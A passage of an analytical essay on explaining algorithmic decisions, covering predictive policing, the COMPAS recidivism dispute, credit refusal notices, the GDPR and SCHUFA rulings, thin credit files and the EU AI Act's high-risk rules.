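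Changes in enforcement can greatly alter arrest figures. Isaac describes how New York's police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences in the 1990s and moved marijuana enforcement from tourist areas and transit towards public housing. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, most heavily in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Public marijuana use is unlikely to have risen twentyfold over the same period.

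Records can also understate crime in the same neighbourhoods. Americans report fewer than half of nonlethal violent incidents and property crimes to the police, and non-white victims report less often than white victims. After Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, one study estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Arrests may exaggerate a neighbourhood's share of drug crime but understate its share of robbery, so anyone who claims that policing has distorted a model's data has to say which offences they mean.

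### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how one such distortion could pass through a predictive policing algorithm. To estimate drug crime without police data, they built a synthetic population with the same demographics as Oakland, California. They combined it with a 2011 national survey on drug use to estimate how many users lived in each small square of the city.

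Drug use was fairly even across Oakland, apart from differences in population density, but in 2010 police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police's drug crime records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each square,

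predicted rate = background rate + contributions from recent crimes

The background rate reflects the square's longer record. Each recent crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that shrinks as the days pass, an idea borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks. Every day, the algorithm flags the squares with the highest predicted rates for extra patrols.

Lum and Isaac ran the predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged map squares that the arrest records already over-represented. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the survey suggested that the groups used drugs at about the same rate.

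So far, the simulation had assumed that extra patrols find no extra crime. Lum and Isaac next increased the crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and added the increased counts to the data for later days. The algorithm's estimates then steadily concentrated crime in the squares it had already flagged.

For example, suppose that drug use is equal in two squares, but police record 12 crimes a month in the first and 10 in the second because they have always patrolled the first more. The algorithm flags the first square, and the extra patrols raise its count to 14.4. The gap in the records has grown from 20% to 44%, even though residents' behavior has not changed. When police retrain the model on those records, the new data seem to confirm its forecast.

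An attribution would correctly show that the algorithm flagged the first square because of its recorded crimes. PredPol's main defence is also about inputs. The company has said that leaving out race data removes the possibility of civil rights violations found with other predictive systems (The Markup, 2021). Neither statement explains to a resident why the records show more crime on their street than on another street where people use drugs just as often. The structural explanation is where police patrolled in earlier years.

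The Markup points out that the study used the published algorithm, not PredPol's actual predictions. Critics add that the company didn't forecast drug crime. Isaac replies that drug crime was the only type with an independent survey to compare against, and that a PredPol lobbyist had told San Francisco's police in writing that the company could predict it.

Another complaint is that people may not use or buy drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum and Isaac worked, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The feedback result also doesn't depend on the survey, but it assumes that patrols uncover more crime, and Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure for this increase instead of measuring it. The assumption is plausible for drug possession, which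 officers find by stopping people, but less so for burglary, which victims usually report.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to court records and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

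| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on the third row, where a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race, so judges could read it the same way for everyone. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who were Northpointe's customers, but that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified.

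The difference in the first row can lead directly to unequal time in custody. Suppose a court adds six months to the sentence of anyone rated higher risk. Among people whom police didn't arrest again, Black defendants would serve an average of about 1.3 months longer than white defendants (6 × (0.45 − 0.23)).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no instrument could have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest (the base rate), and let FPR, FNR and PPV be the table's three rows in order. Then

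FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In Broward County, the base rate *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a new instrument had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. The formula gives an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, equalising two of these rates across groups makes the third unequal. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found an error in how ProPublica assembled its data, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates.

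The proof takes the base rates as given, but these rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, measure arrests. Two hypothetical scenarios would produce exactly the same rates. In one, 60% of each group reoffend, and police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders but only 65% of the white ones. In the other, police arrest 75% of reoffenders in both groups, but 68% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants reoffend.

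COMPAS could give every defendant the same score, with the same attributions and the same table of errors, whether the gap between the two groups came from differences in policing or in offending. If it came from policing, a county that wanted to close the gap would have to look at its police, and many of the white defendants with no new arrest would be reoffenders whom nobody caught. If it came from offending, the county would have to ask why offending differs. Both may well contribute. In any case, someone who asks why the two groups' scores differ needs evidence about policing and offending that the model doesn't contain.

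### What a readable score would have explained

Some of the trouble with COMPAS arose simply because Northpointe kept the calculation secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that researchers should have worried about secrecy before fairness. Several teams had already built simple models that used little more than age and past crimes and predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. A judge could memorise some of the simple models and work out a score without a calculator.

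A simple risk score might give two points to anyone under 25 and one point for each prior arrest. A 22-year-old with four recorded arrests would score 6. If one of those arrests belongs to somebody else with a similar name, the defendant can spot the error and get the score reduced to 5. ProPublica found errors in nearly 4% of a sample of its matches between COMPAS scores and criminal records, because officials had entered names or dates of birth wrongly. Rudin and colleagues also found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, and couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistake in the data or the formula itself.

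A readable score with a published formula would also have settled part of the public argument, because anyone could have looked up how it used age. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for criminal history, age and other factors. Rudin and colleagues replied that this analysis made a false assumption about how COMPAS used age, and that the score didn't necessarily depend on race once they removed the effect of age. They had to infer that effect from the pattern of scores, and their result contradicted Northpointe's documentation.

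But Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Such a model is very easy to read, but reading it would not explain why its errors fell unequally by race. The 22-year-old's score has the same limitation. If police made two of the arrests for marijuana after starting daily patrols of one housing estate, the score would show two points but not the patrols.

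### Bringing policing into the courtroom

There are good reasons to keep such facts out of an individual hearing. As in healthcare, a group's average reveals little about one person, so a judge can't use it to work out how much to adjust a defendant's score.

The information might even do harm. Suppose a defence lawyer, hoping the judge will discount the score, explains that the client lives where jobs are scarce and officers constantly stop young men. The judge may instead take this as a reason to expect another arrest, and that inference would be correct as a forecast of re-arrest. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job paying more than the minimum wage, and according to Northpointe's published description, its violence score adds points for problems with work and education.

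Courts are also badly placed to act on a history of policing. They can't redraw patrol routes, and an inquiry into local enforcement at every bail hearing would keep defendants in jail until it finished. Judges might also reach opposite findings about the same police force. A legislature could study the matter once and then change the rules, the tool or the policing.

These arguments are persuasive against including a full social history in every case, but much weaker against including one sentence stating that the score predicts re-arrest, not offending. A judge deciding on bail wants to know how dangerous it would be to release someone, but a high general score may largely reflect the chance of an arrest for drug possession. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so. A judge who treats the score as a measure of danger will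 misuse it even if every input is correct.

### Who should receive which explanation

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a question about the model, "why did the system deny me credit", from a question about the world, "why am I not credit-worthy". Defendants, judges and legislators can ask both kinds of question, but they can't all use the answers in the same ways.

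A defendant and their lawyer most need to know the inputs, the rule and the target, early enough to correct a false record before the hearing. If a particular arrest resulted from unusual enforcement, the lawyer also needs the evidence about that arrest. The judge needs to know the target, the kinds of arrest it covers and how often the score is wrong for different groups. Evidence about how patrols and reporting shape the records should go to the legislature, the public and whoever chooses the tool. A police force that uses forecasts also needs this evidence, because its own patrols produce the data for later forecasts.

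It is uncertain how well decision-makers would use such information. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American lay people to grant or refuse parole in cases adapted from the Broward County data. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a simulated chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Among people who didn't go on to reoffend, the average gap between races in the rate of refusal was 39.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 19.8 with the recommendation, and 17.0 with the chart as well. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

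The improvement may be largely an artefact of the design. Each participant judged 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, so each participant's unaided gap was calculated from only two non-reoffenders of each race. Fewer cases produce larger gaps by chance, and someone who tossed a coin every time would show average gaps of about 38, 27 and 20 points respectively. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers insignificant, but the coin-toss gaps fall almost as steeply as the real ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that warning judges about a tool's bias would make them fairer.

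### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Courts now use AI for more than risk scores. European Union law restricts some predictions of offending, but general-purpose tools are spreading. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft Copilot, and adopting AI is a core priority of government policy. Language models like Copilot's have no single target like re-arrest, so explaining their part in a ruling means saying what the judge asked for and how much the judge relied on the answer.

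ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin on how people respond to such explanations. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

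Both explanations raised trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked and 4.33 among people told how it had reached its recommendation. People who received an explanation also felt that the court had treated them with more respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust.

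The ruling was imaginary, and participants only had to say whether they intended to appeal. Even with an explanation, they still leaned towards appealing on average. But if the effect holds for real defendants, it has a worrying side. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of being able to contest a ruling, which are that it corrects errors and that it respects the person. The Dublin results suggest that an explanation can make people feel respected while making them less likely to seek a correction.

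That is harmless, and even useful, if the people who drop their appeals would have lost them. The danger is greatest when an explanation is accurate but covers only the model. Suppose a court truthfully tells a defendant that four prior arrests and an age of 22 produced a high score. The defendant confirms both facts and decides not to appeal. They never learn that the score predicts arrest, or that two of the four arrests came from a crackdown on one housing estate, which might have been their best argument. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability in this way.

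An experiment could test for this by giving some participants a sound ruling and others a flawed one, both with the same kind of model-level explanation. If the explanations reduced appeals equally in both groups, courts would have reason not to take higher trust as evidence that their explanations were adequate.

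## Lending: what a refused applicant is told and what it leaves out

Since the 1970s, before machine learning was common, American lenders have had to give people reasons when refusing them credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending discrimination based on race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, a lender that turns someone down must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

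A lender can't simply tell the applicant that their score was too low. It must name the factors that counted most, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary on the rules gives the age of a car as an example. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

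### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose Ruth applies to a lender that awards points for four factors and lends to anyone with at least 160. She has 150.

| Factor | Ruth's record | Ruth's points | Average for all applicants | Average for applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 20 | 50 | 32 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 70% | 25 | 45 | 40 |
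| Recent applications for credit | 3 | 30 | 35 | 33 |
| Payment record | No missed payments | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| Total | | 150 | 195 | 165 |

The lender finds its principal reasons for refusing Ruth by comparing her points with a benchmark, ranking the shortfalls, and turning the largest into standard phrases called reason codes. The commentary accepts either average in the table as the benchmark. Compared with all applicants, Ruth is 30 points short on the length of her credit history, 20 on her use of credit and 5 on recent applications. Compared with people who just passed, she is 15 points short on use of credit, 12 on history and 3 on applications. Her main problem is therefore a short history under the first benchmark and heavy borrowing under the second.

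The comparison with all applicants is a feature attribution under another name. For a model that simply adds up points, SHAP gives the same differences:

150 = 195 (average score) − 30 − 20 − 5 + 10

A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each input, so a lender that uses one has to estimate each input's contribution before choosing reason codes. Different attribution methods can produce different notices for the same refusal.

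With either benchmark, Ruth's notice would probably list her history and her use of credit, but it wouldn't show that she missed by only 10 points. A counterfactual would show which changes could close that gap. Suppose she owes $3,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and the lender gives 40 points instead of 25 to anyone using less than half their limit. If she paid off a little over $1,000, her total would rise to 165 and she would get the loan. She can do less about her history, which is her biggest shortfall in the comparison with all applicants. If five years of history earns 32 points instead of 20, she could reach 162 without paying off any debt, but she would have to wait three years.

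Even good advice depends on conditions that a counterfactual usually omits. If Ruth borrows the $1,000 elsewhere, the new application may lower her score. The lender may raise its cut-off or replace its model while she is saving. Ruth might need a year to save what an applicant on a high salary might save in a month. Waiting for a longer credit history works only for people who already have an account, because others can't start a history until a lender gives them credit.

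### What has changed for American lenders

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that lenders that use complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

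The duty didn't change, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A bank that uses a neural network still owes Ruth its specific reasons, but it has less official guidance on how specific they must be. According to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, but lawyers can still use them in court.

A rule that the agency issued in April 2026 matters more for explanations that go beyond the model. It removes "disparate impact", a principle that Regulation B had recognised for decades, under which a lending policy applied equally to everyone could still be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the agency reasoned that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic doesn't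 refer to a policy's effects.

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position in the Act's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law does allow disparate-impact claims.

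The rule doesn't change Ruth's notice. But a lender that might have to defend a policy's effects has a reason to find out why, for instance, one group's credit histories are shorter and whether another measure would work as well. Fewer lenders are likely to investigate these questions if they don't face that threat.

### The ten-euro contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear what a company had to disclose.

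The case that settled much of this began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the credit agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the logic involved nor adequately justified not doing so. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the court in Vienna had to decide what a sufficient explanation would contain, and it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

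According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of its judgment of 27 February 2025, the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the judgment requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

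Under that standard, the agency can't just hand over its algorithm, because few customers could follow it. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch points out that a detailed account of every step in the computation wouldn't satisfy the Court either. If Ruth's lender used a neural network, a complete list of its weights or of the thousands of sums behind her score would be accurate, but she still wouldn't know that she was refused because of her card balance. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the $1,000 figure does in Ruth's case.

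Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company with this concern must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The refused contract was worth only €120 a year, but an error in the agency's records could cost her much more if other companies also relied on those records, as the ten firms relied on a shared model.

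### SCHUFA and its weights

German courts have since had to apply this judgment to SCHUFA, a credit bureau whose scores lenders, phone companies and landlords use when deciding whether to accept an applicant. SCHUFA compares a person's data with those of statistical groups who had similar records in the past. Blasek (2025) reports that SCHUFA told people in broad terms how it calculated their scores, for instance that it used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but not how much weight each item of data carried.

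*SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that four people sued SCHUFA to find out how its procedure turned their data into a score. SCHUFA had already sent them their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year, including the estimated probability that each person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data. A court in Dresden ruled at least partly in the plaintiffs' favour in October 2025, and SCHUFA appealed.

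On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the rulings against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to Dresden. Hesse notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now.

SCHUFA's victory was narrower than that outcome suggests. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the court's written judgments rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would expose a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

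The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately. The claimants must redraft two requests that the federal court found too vague, and they may get no explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Schebitz thinks the decision raises the hurdles for consumers, while Hesse emphasises that it improves their position on proof. Both readings have support, since the federal court also named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much from consumers.

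### Two people with the same file

Suppose Ruth is 45 and has paid her rent on time for twenty years. When she was younger, banks in her district made few loans, and she got her first credit card only two years ago. Tom is 22 and also got his first card two years ago. If their files match in everything the model uses, they will have the same score, reason codes and counterfactual. A description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" would also be the same for both, as would an account of the weights.

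All these explanations could be accurate and lawful. But they cover only how the data led to the score, so they can't distinguish a man who has only just become an adult from a woman whom lenders passed over for two decades. A structural explanation of why Ruth was refused would start with what happened before anyone recorded her data.

Past exclusion can affect a credit file. For decades from the 1930s, American federal mortgage insurers largely avoided Black neighbourhoods, which left residents with fewer chances to build a record as borrowers. Lenders also commonly reported a married couple's accounts under the husband's name alone, so a widow who had helped to repay loans for thirty years might still have an empty file.

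### What thin files cost

Credit bureaus call a file with few accounts or a short history "thin". Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less lenders can learn from the files of disadvantaged borrowers. They combined the credit reports of 50 million Americans with property and demographic records, then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For rejected applicants, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

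The score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, with an area under the curve (AUC) 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants. The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults. If it were 0.85 for other applicants, it would be about 0.77 to 0.79 for these groups. Using a separate economic model of lenders' decisions, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error, or noise, in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants.

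Noise can hurt applicants even if their scores are right on average. A careful lender trusts a noisy score less and moves its estimate of the applicant towards the average:

estimate = average + *w* × (score − average)

*w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

Here *T* is the standard deviation of applicants' true creditworthiness and *E* is the standard deviation of the score's error. Suppose the average is 50 and *T* is 10, while *E* is 5 for thick files and 11 for thin ones. Then *w* is 0.80 for thick files and 0.45 for thin ones. If two applicants both score 70, the one with the thick file gets an estimate of 66 and the one with the thin file gets 59. A lender that requires an estimate of at least 60 will accept the first and refuse the second.

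In this example, 16% of each group truly deserve a score of 60 or more, but the lender approves 13% of the people with thick files and 7% of those with thin ones. With a lower standard, such as 40, noise would instead raise approvals among people with thin files, because the lender would give more of the weaker applicants the benefit of the doubt. For the American mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half, and that nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to reject.

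Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave some groups more weight in training, and tried machine learning on hundreds of details from credit reports, but the gap in accuracy barely narrowed. Differences in the credit files, including how sparse they were, whether they contained past defaults and how many kinds of loan they covered, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded defaults, and its likely causes are differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable people's finances are.

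These results meet the same test as the healthcare algorithm. An attribution can correctly show that Ruth's history is short, but no study of the scoring model can explain why some groups have thinner files, because that is a question about lending. Blattner and Nelson point to a cycle they call "credit score hysteresis", in which people who can't get credit now have less informative files later, which makes the next refusal more likely. Their estimates measure how much noisy scores harm borrowers, but not how much of the thinness comes from past exclusion and how much from age, recent immigration or a preference for avoiding debt.

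### Rent and employment records

An obvious remedy is to add more information to the applicant's file. Ruth's twenty years of rent payments are good evidence that she pays her bills, and a lender that counted them might accept her.

However, rent and job records also reflect social history. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that such records can act as proxies for unfair lending when banks use them to assess borrowers. Three years earlier, according to PYMNTS (2023), Barr had said that AI could bring credit to people who otherwise couldn't get it but could also amplify biases in its training data.

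This might happen with rent. Suppose two tenants each pay three days late twice a year. One rents from a large company that reports every late payment, and the other from a neighbour who reports none. If members of a minority more often rent from companies that report, the new data will lower their scores more for the same behaviour. Employment records can cause a similar problem when they contain career gaps, which mostly affected women in Smart and Kasirzadeh's hiring example. In both cases the lender's reason code would be true, because the applicant did pay late or stop working. But the notice wouldn't mention that other people's late payments went unrecorded.

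An applicant's options for challenging a rent record also depend on where the lender got it. PYMNTS notes that if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report, so the applicant at least knows where to dispute a false entry.

### Whether Ruth is owed the history

There is a good case for leaving structural explanations out of refusal notices. Ruth can't change where banks lent twenty years ago, and a page about it might distract her from paying off the $1,000 that would get her the loan. The lender also probably doesn't know why her credit file is thin, since some people with the same file simply dislike debt. To find out, it would have to question her about her past, and a guess based on her race or address might be wrong as well as offensive.

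But "lengthen your credit history" is poor advice if it leads Ruth to misunderstand her situation. It suggests that she hasn't shown she can pay regularly, when she has paid regularly for twenty years but nobody recorded it. If she follows the advice, she may borrow money she doesn't need and pay interest just to create a record. She may also conclude that the refusal was her own fault and never question it.

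A more accurate diagnosis would also give Ruth something to do. Under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must, if the applicant asks, consider information suggesting that the history doesn't accurately reflect their creditworthiness. Ruth could send in her rent receipts. A widow could ask the lender to consider accounts in her late husband's name if she can show that they reflect her own creditworthiness. But few applicants are likely to ask if they know only that their history is too short. The claim that structural facts never help an individual is therefore too strong.

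I would not infer from this that every refusal needs a history of lending.

 

Adding two sentences to the notice would provide most of the benefit. One would state that scores based on thin files are less reliable, and the other that the applicant may submit other evidence. To write the first, the lender needs to know how accurate its scores are for different kinds of file, but it doesn't need to know anything about Ruth's district. Ruth would gain a way to contest the refusal and would still have the planning advice in the counterfactual.

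### The regulator as recipient

The full structural account is more useful to someone who can change what credit files contain. Regulation B already changes them by requiring lenders that report to credit bureaus to show both spouses' participation in shared accounts, so that both can build a history. A wife could not have brought about this change by following advice about her own score.

Regulators can also obtain evidence that a single lender lacks. A bank sees how its own borrowers repay but usually learns little about the people it refused, and Blattner and Nelson had to combine several national datasets to study refused applicants. Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle for regulators. Blasek notes that SCHUFA discloses its method to its supervisory authority but withholds the weights from the people it scores.

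Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, are questioning banks closely about their use of AI. If those questions cover only how a model works, the answers will leave out what Ruth's notice left out. Examiners would also need to ask how accurate the scores are for thin files, which groups have such files, and who supplied the rent and employment data.

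A regulator may still decide not to act on what it learns. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, and could help break the cycle of refusals and thin files. NCLC (2026) argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the April rule practically eliminates for-profit lenders' programmes for historically underserved groups. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that in August seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes.

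This is a reason to publish some of the evidence as well as report it to regulators. Credit bureaus could release figures on how accurately their scores predict default for thin and thick credit files without revealing their models' weights. Legislators and consumer groups could then press for better records even if the responsible agency has no plans to require them.

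## How laws draw the line: lists of uses, thresholds and exemptions

Legislators have to decide which uses of machine learning call for an explanation before individual cases arise, such as a bank refusing someone a loan. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, sets a threshold for its duties based on how seriously an automated decision affects a person. Canada's federal government scores each system on a questionnaire and attaches heavier duties to higher scores. The EU's AI Act contains a list of uses.

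### A threshold of effect

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, but the person can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a benefit. The phrase "similarly significantly" is vaguer. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities consider whether the decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, have lasting effects, or exclude them from something.

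This is roughly the stakes test in legal form, with the advantage that it can cover uses nobody foresaw. Its main weakness is the word "solely". If a loan officer considers the score with other evidence before refusing Ruth, she loses just as much, but Article 22 may not apply. However, in the first SCHUFA case the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The threshold also applies to one decision at a time, so it fits badly with small losses that add up, such as when a shop refuses someone a $2 discount every week.

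### A graded score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and how reversible the effects are. Riskier answers add more points, and the total determines the system's impact level.

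| Level | Share of possible points | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent |

At level I, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, someone who is refused a benefit is entitled to an explanation of the decision in their case, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

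A score can distinguish a minor grant from a decision to deport someone, even if the same department handles both. But because the points are added up, low risks in some areas can offset a grave risk in another. On a simplified questionnaire with ten equally weighted topics, a system with the worst possible answer on severity and no points for anything else would score 10% and be placed in level I. Safeguards also lower the total. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the system's score. A system at 55% would then drop from level III to level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. The directive doesn't cover Canadian banks or private employers.

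### Eight areas and a closed list

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two routes to the legal category of high-risk system. One covers AI in products that need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. The other covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
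- essential private services and essential public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Act lists specific uses, and only those uses count as high-risk. Here the Act follows Robbins's reasoning that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the domain. The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses. Reed Smith notes that this year's amendments to the Act added none.

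Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's page still presents them as a draft, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

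Under the draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, as its provider (usually the developer) describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that advertises a system for a high-risk use can't avoid the high-risk classification by putting a disclaimer in the terms of service. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. An organisation that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose may itself become subject to the provider's duties.

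### Four exemptions and an exception

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions. For each condition, the European Commission gives examples of systems that meet it and systems that do not.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
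| It improves finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

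The conditions for exemption are all meant to identify systems that don't materially influence the outcome. If a system meets one of them, its provider doesn't have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk, but the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly.

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its usual pattern could fall under the third condition. If it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk. Most of the models in earlier sections, including credit scores and COMPAS, are built to evaluate people and so could never qualify for an exemption.

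Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what a system is for, and human oversight is already required of high-risk systems. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. This approach is a clear improvement on the GDPR's rule for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process.

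Providers also can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts. If one module extracts facts from a benefits claim, a second ranks the claim and a third drafts the decision, the Commission would assess all three together, even if the first would be exempt by itself. The same applies to AI agents that act in sequence towards a high-risk purpose.

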